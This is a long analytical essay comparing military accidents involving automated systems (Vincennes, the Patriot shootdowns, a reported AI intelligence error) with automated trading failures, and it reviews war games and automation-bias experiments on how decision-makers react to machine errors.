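The cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people on board. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding reconstructs the incident in *Machine Failing*, a study of how software contributes to military accidents. The ship was in Iranian waters in the Strait of Hormuz, investigating reports that Iranian speedboats had attacked merchant ships. Its Aegis combat system tracked and classified aircraft and could automate much of the process of firing at them. The crew mistook Iran Air flight 655 for an F-14 fighter and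 fired two missiles four minutes after the plane appeared on radar.

The official investigation concluded that Aegis had supplied accurate data. The data showed the aircraft climbing, as an airliner would after take-off, but the crew reported it descending towards them. Investigators attributed the crew's error to stress and "scenario fulfilment". In scenario fulfilment, which is close to what Jervis would have predicted, a trained crew unconsciously disregards evidence that does not fit the attack it expects.

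Ding gives more weight to the displays. Aegis did not show how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing, so operators had to compare readings taken at different times and calculate the change in their heads or on paper. One of them may have mistaken the falling distance to the aircraft for a falling altitude. A reconstruction by Kristen Ann Dotterway, a naval officer, suggests another possible cause. The system may have automatically given the airliner a new track number and assigned the old one to an American aircraft landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. When the crew checked the old number, the system would have correctly shown that the American aircraft was descending.

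Both explanations could be true. Even a crew expecting an attack might have noticed on a clear display that the aircraft was climbing, and a calmer crew might have checked a confusing display more carefully.

American officials first said that the ship had shot down an F-14. Later that day they acknowledged that it was an airliner but said it had been descending, which the navy's own investigation later contradicted. President Reagan expressed regret and called the shootdown a proper defensive action. Iran's government called it deliberate and sued the United States at the International Court of Justice. In 1996 the United States agreed to compensate the victims' families without accepting legal liability.

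Iran had good reason to doubt that the USS Vincennes had shot down its airliner by mistake. Iran was at war with Iraq, which the United States was helping, and the Vincennes had been fighting Iranian boats that morning. The crew had also fired on purpose, so the United States was asking Iran to believe that they had misidentified the target, which is harder to demonstrate than an accidental launch. However, Iran did not escalate, and about two weeks later it accepted a ceasefire with Iraq. Some historians think the shootdown contributed to that decision because Iranian leaders mistook it for a sign that the United States was entering the war.

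### Patriot batteries and allied aircraft

American Patriot batteries, which shoot down aircraft and missiles, endangered three friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 23 March, a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado and killed both crew members. Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired a missile at the battery and destroyed it. About a week later, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Ding calculates that these incidents were a quarter of the system's 12 engagements in the war.

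The British inquiry found that the Patriot system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The Patriot crew believed the missile was heading for them and had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The F/A-18 incident probably had a different cause. When several Patriot radars operated close together and tracked the same aircraft, their pulses could produce "ghost tracks" that looked like ballistic missiles.

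The British government treated the loss of the Tornado as an accident, and its forces kept fighting beside the Americans. It knew the battery's mission and had no reason to think the Americans wanted to kill British airmen. Britain could also investigate the shootdown itself, although the weapon was American, whereas Pakistan had no such access after India's accidental missile launch in 2022.

The F-16 incident is more worrying for a stand-off between rivals. A battery's radar mistakenly treated a friendly aircraft as a target, and the pilot destroyed the battery instead of waiting for an explanation. Nobody died, but being on the same side as the battery's crew did not stop the pilot from firing. Two hostile governments might find out what had happened only after their forces had fired on each other.

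Better technology has not ended such mistakes. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes how an American cruiser mistook a jet from its own carrier group for a cruise missile fired by Yemen's Houthi rebels in December 2024. Houthi missiles and drones were attacking the group at the time, which made the wrong identification easier to believe.

### Why military software produces such accidents

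Ding objects that scholars who apply normal-accident and high-reliability theories to military software mostly study what happens after the armed forces start using it. By then, contractors and procurement officials have made most of the choices that affect safety. He cites a study of military aviation mishaps which found that 70 to 90 per cent of safety-relevant decisions were made in the earliest stage of design.

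The American military has typically developed software through a "waterfall" process, in which officials and contractors write down the requirements, then design, build and test the system in sequence. Its operators usually see it only near the end. Ding argues that this causes accidents in several ways. Operators may get a confusing display, and developers may miss dangers because they do not know how operators will use the system. When operators find a serious problem, it is often too late or too expensive to redesign anything.

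The Vincennes shootdown illustrates the problem with displays. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, the company that built Aegis, had served in the Vietnam War on ships with earlier versions of such systems. He argued for an indicator that would show how an aircraft's altitude was changing, but was overruled. He also recalled that the navy discussed the written requirements with the contractor in a single meeting of a few hours. Hindsight may have shaped his memories, but auditors had raised related concerns before the shootdown. The GAO had already finished its interviews for a report that criticised Aegis testing as unrealistic, partly because crews could guess when and from where a simulated attack would come. The navy's 153-page investigation of the shootdown does not mention RCA.

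Developers can misjudge how soldiers will use a system. In 1991, a timing error caused a Patriot battery in Saudi Arabia to miss a real attack, and an Iraqi Scud missile killed 28 American soldiers. The error grew the longer the computer ran. Engineers knew about it and had written a correction, but they had not made it a priority because they did not expect soldiers to run the computer for so long without restarting it.

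The 2003 shootdowns are Ding's best evidence. Training exercises had already shown that the Patriot missile system had trouble telling friendly aircraft from hostile ones, and a Pentagon advisory panel was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed the problem. Complexity cannot explain why people leave a known fault in place, and better-trained crews could not have rewritten the software. Ding accepts that the ghost tracks fit Perrow's theory better, because developers would have struggled to predict them.

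Ding's theory cannot by itself explain why accidents happened in these cases and not in others. The waterfall process may make accidents more likely, but if most American military software was developed that way, so were many systems that were never involved in shooting down an airliner. All of Ding's cases are American, which he attributes to access to records and interviewees. He includes a contrasting case, the air force's Kessel Run software in the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, where developers worked more closely with users and revised the software as they went, but one success is not enough to measure how much safer that approach is.

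The theory still suggests useful questions for investigators to ask about the Chinese ship, such as who allowed analysts to use a chatbot for this work and whether anyone considered that it could put its own errors into an official format. Commercial AI companies revise their products often, which Ding would count in their favour. But he also warns that adapting commercial software to what military operators learn in the field may cost too much.

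If auditors or engineers had described a defect in writing before it caused an incident, their records could also help a government prove that the incident was an accident. The records would be more convincing than an explanation that appeared afterwards, but the government would have to publish them and admit that it had kept using a weapon it knew to be faulty.

### Comparing the cases

The cases differ in ways that affected how the other side responded.

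| Case | Level of tension | Speed of admission | Damage | Whether the victim had reason to accept an accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese ship, 2026 | The United States was at war with Iran, not China | CNN reported it months later; the Pentagon has not confirmed it | None, because officials called off the boarding | China never had to decide, but would have seen a deliberate boarding on a false charge |
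| BrahMos, 2022 | Moderate, with a ceasefire in Kashmir | Two days, and only after Pakistan's announcement | Some property, no deaths | Some: a single unarmed missile, but a late explanation that later changed |
| Vincennes, 1988 | High, with fighting that morning | The same day, with important errors | 290 civilians killed | Little |
| Patriot and Tornado, 2003 | None between Britain and the United States, but both were fighting Iraq | The same day | Two airmen killed | A great deal |

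The United States acknowledged shooting down the airliner and the Tornado on the day of each incident, but Iran alleged a deliberate attack and Britain did not. Their existing relationships with the United States seem to have mattered more than the speed of the admission, as Jervis's theory would suggest. A prompt admission might still help between rivals that are wary but not already fighting. The BrahMos case does not test this because India did not promptly admit the launch.

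The amount of damage does not predict retaliation in these cases either. Iran suffered by far the greatest loss and had the least reason to believe the explanation, but it went to court. It was exhausted by eight years of war and far weaker than the United States. A stronger state, or one that expected a larger attack to follow, might have acted differently.

Four cases are too few to separate these influences or to show how often an error would lead to war. Britain was an ally, and the mistake it suffered was quick and fairly clear, so either factor could explain its calm reaction. The only case in which a weapon crossed a border between nuclear-armed rivals involved no deaths and no wider crisis. The cases show only that automated systems and their operators have killed people by mistake, that a victim has rejected an explanation whose main points were probably true, and that an AI error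 has reportedly come close to causing a military operation against a nuclear power.

Governments can also hide some errors more easily than others. India could not conceal a missile lying in a Pakistani field, and the United States could not conceal a missing airliner. An intelligence error that officials catch in time leaves no wreckage, and the Chinese ship incident became public only because people who knew about it talked to reporters.

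## Automated trading failures compared with military ones

Regulators can reconstruct a failure in automated trading almost second by second, because exchanges keep detailed order records and have no military secrets to protect. Markets are therefore a good place to study fast programs that react to one another in ways nobody intended. Writers on military automation have borrowed the idea of a "flash war" from markets, meaning a hypothetical conflict in which automated systems escalate faster than people can intervene. The comparison is useful only if armed forces resemble markets in the ways that mattered in the trading failures.

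### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

American share prices were already falling on 6 May 2010 because of the debt crisis in Europe. In mid-afternoon they plunged a further 5 to 6 per cent within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. Two regulators investigated: the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees shares, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures. Their final report, *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, identifies a single large sale at the start of the plunge.

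At 2:32 p.m. a mutual-fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures that follow the S&P 500 index, worth about $4.1 billion in total. The company was selling to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. It set the program to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The sale took 20 minutes. The same company had earlier sold 75,000 contracts using people and several programs that took account of price and time, and that sale had taken more than five hours.

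But trading volume was a poor measure of how many people wanted to buy. Many of the early buyers were probably high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell in fractions of a second and rarely hold much for long. They soon began selling the contracts again, often to one another. This raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster, although few lasting buyers had appeared. In 14 seconds shortly after 2:45, the high-frequency firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. Meanwhile, other traders were buying the cheap futures and selling the matching shares, which pushed stock prices down too.

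At 2:45:28 the Chicago exchange's software paused trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to rise, even though the fund's program kept selling until about 2:51.

The most extreme prices were in individual shares, many of which kept falling after the E-Mini had started to recover. Many firms had set their trading programs to stop if prices moved too far, so that staff could check the cause. According to the regulators' final report, the staff had to consider whether the prices came from faulty data, and some feared a "cataclysmic event" that they had not yet heard about. A significant number of firms left the market altogether. Some sellers could then trade only with dealers who had posted bids of a penny to satisfy a rule, never expecting anyone to accept them. Some buyers paid $100,000 a share. By about 3:00, people had checked their data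 and most prices were back to normal. The main indices closed about 3 per cent down.

The SEC later described how, as the markets closed, the exchanges agreed to cancel any trade made between 2:40 and 3:00 at a price at least 60 per cent away from the 2:40 price. This removed more than 20,000 trades. An investor who had sold at half the 2:40 price still bore the loss.

*The Flash Crash*, a study of the exchange's transaction records, concluded that high-frequency trading firms did not cause the crash, because they had traded in the same way on the three previous days. This is compatible with the official account, in which most programs did roughly what their owners wanted but their combined effect caused the harm. In a survey the month after the crash, however, over 80 per cent of American retail advisers named excessive reliance on computers and high-frequency trading as the main contributors.

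### Knight Capital on 1 August 2012

Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in listed American shares, lost more than $460 million because of a fault in its own systems. The SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), traces the loss to one server missed during a software update. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

A technician copied new software to only seven of the eight servers that sent Knight's orders to the exchanges. The eighth still held a program that the firm had stopped using in 2003. The new software reused the switch that had once turned this program on, so when customers' orders arrived on 1 August, the eighth server ran the old program. That program was supposed to split a large order into small ones and stop once it had bought or sold enough. But in 2005 engineers had moved the function that counted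 the shares and had not retested the program, so it kept sending orders long after it had filled the original ones.

In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and owed about $3.15 billion of others it had sold without owning.

Knight's staff had warnings and time to respond. Before the market opened, an internal system sent them 97 e-mails that mentioned the old program, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Once trading began, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account and could not quickly tell where it came from. Engineers then removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, which activated the old program there too. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect from the market.

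Some of Knight Capital's failures closely resemble NORAD's false alarms. In October 2011, Knight left data from a weekend test in a live system and lost nearly $7.5 million when trading began on Monday. In November 1979, simulated missiles similarly reached NORAD's live screens during a test. On 6 June 1980, people trying to deal with a fault at NORAD made it happen again, as also happened at Knight. The SEC criticized Knight for responding to earlier incidents by preventing only the exact problem that had just occurred.

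Knight's failure happened even though the SEC had required brokers since 2011 to have controls against erroneous orders, and Knight's chief executive had signed a certificate about those controls in March 2012. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

### When a market failure looks like an attack

A market failure can also make people suspect an attack. On 8 July 2015, United Airlines grounded all its flights at about 8:30 a.m. because of a router fault. The New York Stock Exchange stopped trading at 11:32, and minutes later the *Wall Street Journal*'s home page failed. McCrank (2015) reported in *NYSE shut down for nearly four hours by technical glitch* that investors were already nervous about Chinese shares and Greek debt.

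When the New York Stock Exchange suffered an outage, one trading firm at first feared that hackers had broken in, an executive there told Markets Media (*NYSE outage draws scrutiny*). At a Senate hearing that afternoon, a senator said she did not believe in coincidences. FBI director James Comey answered that "we are not big believers in coincidence either", but he saw no sign of an intrusion, The Hill reports. Richard Clarke, the former White House official who had described the Solar Sunrise case, was also hesitant to dismiss the failures as coincidence, according to ABC7 News.

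By 1 p.m., about 90 minutes after the halt, the Department of Homeland Security had told CNN (2015) that it saw no sign of malicious activity. The exchange reopened at 3:10 p.m. and explained the cause the next day. Finextra's *Nyse blames bungled software update for outage* reports that the exchange had begun installing new software on the Tuesday evening, and that the gateways through which customers connected did not have a matching configuration. The executive who had feared hackers said he worried much less once he knew about the upgrade.

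The newspaper's page apparently crashed because so many readers wanted news of the other two failures, according to The Washington Times (2015). One outage had helped cause another without any attacker. Someone who saw only the timing could easily have thought the outages were planned.

Regulators also had to consider whether an attack had caused the 2010 flash crash. The CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), published 12 days after the crash, found no evidence of hacking or terrorism but could not completely rule them out.

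The two episodes are weak evidence that a financial failure could start a conflict. They show that traders and officials consider an attack when a market fails, but not that a government would act on that suspicion, and neither happened during a military crisis. A failed exchange also puts less pressure on leaders than a failed warning network, because they can still detect incoming missiles. It would probably matter most if military systems were failing on the same day, when it would add to suspicion of an attack.

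### How trading halts work

A circuit breaker halts an automated process when it passes a set limit. The one that paused the E-Mini acts slightly before the price passes its limit. Many investors leave standing orders to sell if a price drops to a certain level, and those sales can push the price low enough to trigger other people's orders. The Chicago exchange's software briefly stops trading when it calculates that such a chain would carry the price outside a set range. It had done so several times during the 2008 financial crisis.

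American exchanges also had circuit breakers for the whole market, but Benzinga's *SEC report lessons learned from the flash crash* quotes the regulators' finding that none of these came into effect on 6 May. The exchanges therefore proposed a halt for single stocks. In the version the SEC described that month, trading in a stock would stop for five minutes if its price moved 10 per cent within five minutes. Price bands later replaced this rule. Under them, the exchange refuses trades outside a range around the recent average price, and pauses trading only if the price stays at the edge of that range. A penny bid for a $40 share falls outside any such range, so nobody can accidentally sell at that price.

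A pause gives people time to check their data and gives buyers time to arrive. The E-Mini recovered after a pause of only five seconds, but this is one case, and prices had by then fallen far enough to attract bargain hunters anyway. Evidence from the New York Stock Exchange, which slowed trading in some shares while its competitors carried on, is less favorable. Some people told the regulators that the slowdown made the fall worse because orders went to exchanges with fewer buyers. Others thought it had drawn buyers in. The preliminary findings did not settle the question.

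The prospect of a halt may even cause the selling that the halt is meant to prevent. A trader who sees a price nearing the limit and does not want to be stuck with the shares during a halt has a reason to sell immediately. Economists call this the magnet effect. They disagree about how strong it is, and it is hard to measure because a price close to the limit is usually falling for other reasons too.

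### From flash crash to flash war

Defense One's 2015 essay *When 'Killer Robots' Declare War* uses the price of a fly genetics textbook to illustrate the danger of interacting programs. Two Amazon booksellers used software to set their prices. One charged 1.27059 times the other's price, and the other charged 0.9983 times the first one's. These multiply to about 1.268, so the price rose by roughly 27 per cent each time both programs had adjusted it. At that rate, a $100 book would cost more than $23 million after 52 rounds. The textbook's price passed $23.6 million in April 2011.

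In the earlier example based on Schelling, two governments' fears of each other settled because each reaction was smaller than the one that caused it. The booksellers' prices could not settle because the combined reaction to a price change was larger than the change itself, and nobody was checking the result.

The essay then describes a hypothetical conflict between two countries whose cyber defences automatically strike back at the source of an intrusion. One country breaks into the other's network to steal information. The victim's software attacks the intruder's computers, whose own defences respond, and each round may cross a threshold beyond which the software is allowed to attack more networks. If operators notice the exchange, neither side wants to stop first, because its rival's software might continue. The essay acknowledges that striking back in this way was not American policy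 and would be extremely difficult.

Paul Scharre, who co-wrote *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, has done much to popularise the idea of a flash war. *Preventing a flash war*, a 2025 article from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law by an army officer, a mathematician and a former bond trader, extends the idea to software that advises commanders. Commanders with only minutes to respond to a reported invasion might approve whatever the software recommended. However, the article overstates how fast the market fell. It puts the Dow Jones index's fall at more than 9 per cent in five minutes, whereas the official report describes a sudden fall of 5 to 6 per cent in the major indices, after an earlier fall of about 4 per cent.

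The two pieces differ on whether keeping a person in the decision process would help. Defense One calls that person a "human circuit breaker" and relies on the popular version of Stanislav Petrov's story. The 2025 article suggests that people might only delay escalation or make it worse. The Knight Capital failure supports the more pessimistic view, since staff watched the fault for much of an hour and spread it to seven more servers. A person can stop such a failure only if they understand it or have permission to switch the system off without understanding it.

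### Comparing the stakes

Even a very expensive trading failure differs from a military one in several ways.

| Question | Automated trading | Rival armed forces |
|---|---|---|
| Do losses have a limit? | Usually: Knight lost $460 million, and the market closed 3 per cent down | Not reliably, because each response may be larger than the last |
| Can anyone reverse them? | In part: exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades | Crews can stand down, but nobody can undo a strike |
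| Can a referee stop everyone? | Yes, if the exchanges act together | No |
| Can somebody exploit a pause? | To some extent, by selling before it or trading elsewhere | Yes: the side that stops first may be attacked |
| Does the other side's intention matter? | Little, when deciding which trades to cancel | A great deal |
| How soon does the truth emerge? | After a day in 2015, and nearly five months in 2010 | Sometimes within minutes, sometimes never to the rival's satisfaction |

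The slow investigation of the flash crash did little harm. *Statement by SEC Chairman Schapiro and CFTC Chairman Gensler* (Schapiro and Gensler, 2010) announced the joint findings on 1 October, but the exchanges had agreed to cancel the worst trades on the day of the crash. They did not need to know who had caused it or why, because they could identify those trades by price alone. Governments have no such rule for an unexplained missile. In 2022, Pakistan could not tell from the path of the Indian missile whether India had meant to fire it.

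The limit on financial losses is less certain than the others. A crash that brought down several large banks could do lasting damage to people who had never owned a share. But the exchange could still halt trading while governments decided what to do, and no trader could reasonably treat the halt as preparation for an attack.

The dispute about New York's slower trading suggests that a referee also has to control every place where the action can continue. The 2025 article acknowledges that war has no equivalent of an exchange, and raises the concern that a military pause could favour an aggressor who stayed just below the limit that triggered it. The magnet effect suggests that a commander who expected an automatic halt would also have a reason to seize ground before it began.

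### How far the analogy holds

A flash war is most plausible where software sets the pace of the fighting. Cyber defences can react to each other in fractions of a second, and so could two groups of armed drones operating close together. The programs might carry out many attacks before an officer on either side understood that fighting had started.

Nuclear forces differ from automated trading because missiles take minutes to arrive and people decide whether to respond. Software that could order retaliation in a second would have little advantage over a president who took several minutes, unless the government feared losing its missiles or communications first. It would also leave no time for another sensor to expose a false alarm. The more realistic danger is that a fast conflict sets off a slower one. Two automated cyber defences responding to each other might break into a communications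 link that also served nuclear forces, and the victim's leaders would then face the problem that Acton described.

Another advantage of the market was that people could make money by buying shares once prices fell far enough. This helped end the flash crash while the original program was still selling. In war, nobody profits in the same way from reversing an escalation. Fear of retaliation can restrain leaders, but only if they have time to think about it, and an automated system would not feel it.

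The analogy also overstates the role of the error itself. Knight's faulty program did damage directly by making bad trades, without any other firm having to misunderstand it. The faulty chip of June 1980 harmed nobody and could have led to war only through people's reactions to it. Limiting what a faulty system can do would have saved Knight most of its money, but it offers little protection against a fault whose only effect is to frighten people.

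The flash crash is the closer parallel because frightened people caused some of the harm. Traders who suspected a catastrophe withdrew, which was sensible for each firm but made prices worse for everyone. However, a government's precautions can alarm its rival, whereas a firm threatens nobody by leaving the market.

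## War games and experiments with human decision-makers

Researchers put people into invented crises and record their decisions because market records cannot show how leaders would react if a military system failed. In a war game, players usually act as a government and discuss what to do. In a survey experiment, each person reads a short description and answers questions, and the researchers vary a detail to see whether the answers change.

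### A vulnerable nuclear command

In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) describe a war game they ran with 580 players in 115 teams, at sites including the US Naval War College, Stanford University and Sandia, a nuclear-weapons laboratory. More than half of the players were professionals with at least 15 years' experience, and about one in six had nuclear expertise.

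Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of a nuclear power. An equally strong neighbour had stirred up an uprising in one of the country's border regions and taken the region over. In a second scenario, the neighbour invaded, mobilised its nuclear forces and was considering using them first. The researchers gave some teams an exploit, a cyber weapon that would probably cut off the neighbour's ability to launch nuclear weapons. Other teams learned from intelligence reports that the neighbour had such a weapon against them. A third group received both the exploit and the reports, and a control group received neither.

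None of the teams with only a vulnerability used nuclear weapons in either scenario. In the second scenario, 21 per cent of the teams with only an exploit used them, as did 11 per cent of the teams with both. Teams with only a vulnerability were also the least likely to put their nuclear forces on alert in that scenario, whereas almost 90 per cent of the teams with an exploit did so. These results do not fit the idea that leaders fire early because they fear losing their weapons, since the teams with only a vulnerability should then have been the most likely to fire.

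Many players on the vulnerable teams said the weakness made them more cautious about nuclear weapons (60 per cent in the first scenario and 48 per cent in the second). Some doubted that their weapons would work. The exploit seems to have made other teams overconfident, even though the researchers described it in almost the same guarded words as the vulnerability. In the second scenario, just over 30 per cent of the teams without an exploit wrote one into their plans anyway. Forty-three teams planned to attack the neighbour's ability to use its nuclear weapons, and 39 of those plans relied on hacking.

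These results count against part of Acton's argument, since teams that believed their nuclear command was at risk did not rush to fire. However, nothing failed in the game. The vulnerable teams knew that the neighbour could disable their network, but they never had to judge whether an outage was an attack.

Some remedies that vulnerable teams chose would make a technical fault much more dangerous. Many teams gave lower-level commanders advance authority to launch, or automated the launch decision. One team that had both the exploit and the vulnerability told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command network. Under that order, a commander who mistook a bad software update for a cyberattack could start a nuclear war.

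The game's main weakness is that it had no opponent. Teams wrote a plan and never saw the neighbour's reply, so the game did not test how a rival would interpret an alert. Schneider and colleagues also deliberately made the exploit more powerful than a real one is likely to be. The nuclear results depend on few teams, because the 9 per cent that used nuclear weapons in the second scenario were about ten teams at most.

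### Doubt about who attacked

*A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War* (Harding, Dickson and Pusztaszeri, 2025) describes three games at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Senior experts from government, industry and research played cabinet-level officials responding to a deadly cyberattack on the United States.

In the Russian scenario, Moscow had resumed its offensive in Ukraine, and a cyberattack on the American power grid left millions without heat in winter and indirectly killed a few. One security company blamed the Russian government, another blamed activists, and the intelligence agencies had not reached a judgement. Some players wanted to accuse Russia immediately. Others thought they could do little until they knew more, and one complained that "we are not sure who to impose costs against". In the Iranian scenario, a cyberattack breached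 the Hoover Dam and killed thousands, and the intelligence agencies were highly confident that Iran was responsible. The players immediately called for military strikes. They used the word "kinetic", meaning physical force, 20 times in that game and twice in the Russian one.

The games cannot show whether doubt about the attacker held the players back, because the Iranian scenario also had far more deaths and a weaker adversary. Harding and colleagues acknowledge that they would need more games to separate these influences. The players in the Russian game also heard that cyber weapons for retaliation would take weeks to prepare, so they might have waited even if they had been certain who the attacker was.

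The Chinese scenario is closest to the stand-off in the strait. In it, China had already imposed a quarantine on Taiwan and disrupted American military communications when a cyberattack on a Chicago water plant poisoned thousands of people, killing some. The intelligence agencies again had low confidence about who was responsible. This time the players seemed less troubled by the question, apparently because China was already moving against Taiwan and was therefore the obvious suspect, as Jervis would have expected. Doubt about who is responsible may therefore restrain a government mainly when there is no obvious suspect, and the officers in the strait would have one.

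When the organisers asked, most players in all three games said the attacker's intent did not matter. One explained: "We have to deal with results, so I care less about their intent." In the Chinese game, the player acting as chief of staff argued that anyone who puts lye into drinking water knows people will die. This is discouraging for a government that hopes to calm a crisis by proving it meant no harm. But the players were responding to real attacks within the game. They might have cared more about intent if the suspect had plausibly claimed a weapon had gone off by mistake.

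The public also seems to treat cyberattacks as less provocative than physical ones. In survey experiments that Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider published in 2019, Americans were less willing to support retaliation by force for a cyberattack than for other kinds of attack with the same effects. Schneider suggests in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* that hacking may not arouse the same emotions as more visible uses of force. Some of the CSIS players reacted similarly. One player in the Russian game distinguished the blackout from "a real act of war" because the deaths were indirect.

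This makes war over an ordinary outage less likely, but it applies less well to a missile-warning network. Survey respondents judge an attack by the harm it has already done. A government whose warning screens have gone blank has suffered almost no harm yet but fears what might come next.

### Machines that act without orders

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) describes a war game in which players had both crewed and autonomous systems. Players could choose how much the systems did on their own, and used these settings to show resolve. The speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation.

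Using autonomy settings as signals would complicate any later apology. Suppose a government switches its air-defence batteries to their most autonomous setting to look determined, and one of them shoots down a patrol aircraft. The government could truthfully say that nobody ordered the shot, but its rival could point out that somebody chose the setting.

RAND also concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding an opponent's signals, especially attempts to de-escalate. The game showed that fast machines can draw players into unintended escalation, but a single exploratory game cannot establish how often that would happen or whether crewed forces would have avoided it.

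In a later RAND exercise, described in *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), participants in four sessions acted as the president's senior national-security advisers during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Every session used this scenario, so the exercise cannot show whether people would have reacted differently to the same damage from a foreign government. Testing that would require presenting every group with the same damage and varying only the explanation, such as a deliberate attack, an officer's mistake or a program acting without orders, which none of these games did.

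### How readily people follow a machine

Researchers have used much simpler tasks to measure automation bias more precisely. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft with some features obscured and had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether each belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then usually received advice, supposedly from an AI program or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied the source of the advice, whether it was correct, and whether the adviser had completed "extensive testing and training".

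Participants who received advice changed their answer 23 per cent of the time. With an AI adviser, this depended partly on how much they knew about AI. People with the least background in AI had about a 20 per cent chance of switching, compared with 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that people who know a little about AI overestimate how well they understand it. The 16 per cent figure is the least certain because very few participants knew much about AI, and only 25 participants answered both knowledge questions correctly.

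Self-confidence mattered too. People who got every practice picture wrong followed an AI adviser more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those with perfect scores. Participants also switched slightly more often in the harder rounds. This is a concern for warning crews, who may have good reason to doubt their own judgement when they face a failure they have never seen before. Age made almost no difference once the researchers allowed for other characteristics. After the false report about the Chinese ship, officials claimed that younger analysts trust AI too readily, and this result is some evidence against that.

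These participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, and changing an answer is often the right thing to do. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, partly addressed both problems. They gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They focused on the easier rounds, where a careful person could check the AI's advice against the picture.

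The cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 per cent of these trials and the public group in 9.0 per cent. These figures understate the problem because they include many trials in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the cadets followed it about 8 per cent of the time and the public group about 18 per cent, after adjustments for age, practice scores and other differences. The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser had supposedly completed its testing, while the public group hardly distinguished between tested and untested advisers.

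Military training may explain the difference, but the comparison cannot prove it. The researchers surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and AI tools became far more familiar in between. Fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey. The cadets were also not yet officers, and none had spent years watching a system that was nearly always right. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more of these errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varies. Operators would therefore find it hard to doubt a missile-warning program that failed after working well for a decade.

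Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, and conclude that people undervalue good advice more often than they accept bad advice. The 45 per cent figure is probably too high, because the analysis almost certainly includes trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. If so, a cadet who was right from the start and kept that answer would count as having rejected the advice. The cadets had five easy rounds each, and four of the nine possible conditions involved an AI adviser, which would give about 524 easy trials with AI advice. The analysis includes 516, so few if any can have been left out. The researchers accept that they cannot fully separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

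The same difficulty affects their reading of the Vincennes shootdown as a case of people rejecting a correct machine. The crew did ignore accurate data, but the confusing displays that Ding describes could explain this even if the crew did not distrust the system.

Officers can also follow bad advice without being biased themselves. Kahn and colleagues warn that standing procedures might require staff to trust an algorithm more than they should, in which case a well-trained officer would make the same mistake as a careless one. The bomber crews who started their engines in June 1980 were also following procedure.

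### Why doubt delays some people and hurries others

The CSIS players mostly waited when they were unsure who had attacked, but psychological experiments suggest that people in a hurry tend to assume an act was intentional. In experiments published in 2008, the psychologist Evelyn Rosset gave people sentences about acts that could be deliberate or accidental, such as setting a house on fire. Those who had to answer quickly judged more of the acts to be intentional. Rosset concluded that people assume intention by default and need some effort to consider an accident. Her sentences described individuals in everyday life, so the result is weak evidence about how governments would react.

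The two findings are compatible, because a leader can assume that a rival meant harm and still decide not to retaliate. Differences between the situations might also explain why people reacted as they did.

| Situation | What people were unsure about | Time available | Who decided | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable teams in the nuclear game | Whether their weapons would work | About three hours for both scenarios | A team | No nuclear use |
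| CSIS players, Russian scenario | Who had attacked | A long discussion | A group of senior experts | Most hesitated to retaliate |
| Rosset's participants | Whether an act was intentional | Seconds, for those who had to hurry | One person | Hurried people saw more intention |
| Officers with blank warning screens (hypothetical) | Whether anyone had attacked, and what would follow | Possibly minutes | A few officers, then a leader | Unknown |

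Nobody has varied all these conditions in one experiment, so any explanation is an inference. The most plausible one is that doubt leads to delay when waiting carries little risk. In the Russian scenario the damage was already done, and the United States could retaliate as easily in a month as that afternoon. But a government that fears a missile strike within minutes may lose its forces by waiting. The kind of doubt probably matters as well. Players who did not know who had attacked them had nobody to retaliate against, whereas officers in a naval stand-off would know whom to suspect.

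Groups may also correct hasty individuals. One player in the nuclear game, acting as head of state, wrote of being "overruled and impeached" by colleagues for wanting to use nuclear weapons. A duty officer has no cabinet to challenge his or her judgment and must describe the failure to superiors almost immediately. If time pressure does make people see intention, the failure is most likely to be mistaken for an attack at this stage. The cabinet might then deliberate carefully about how to respond without asking whether an attack had occurred.

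### How players differ from leaders

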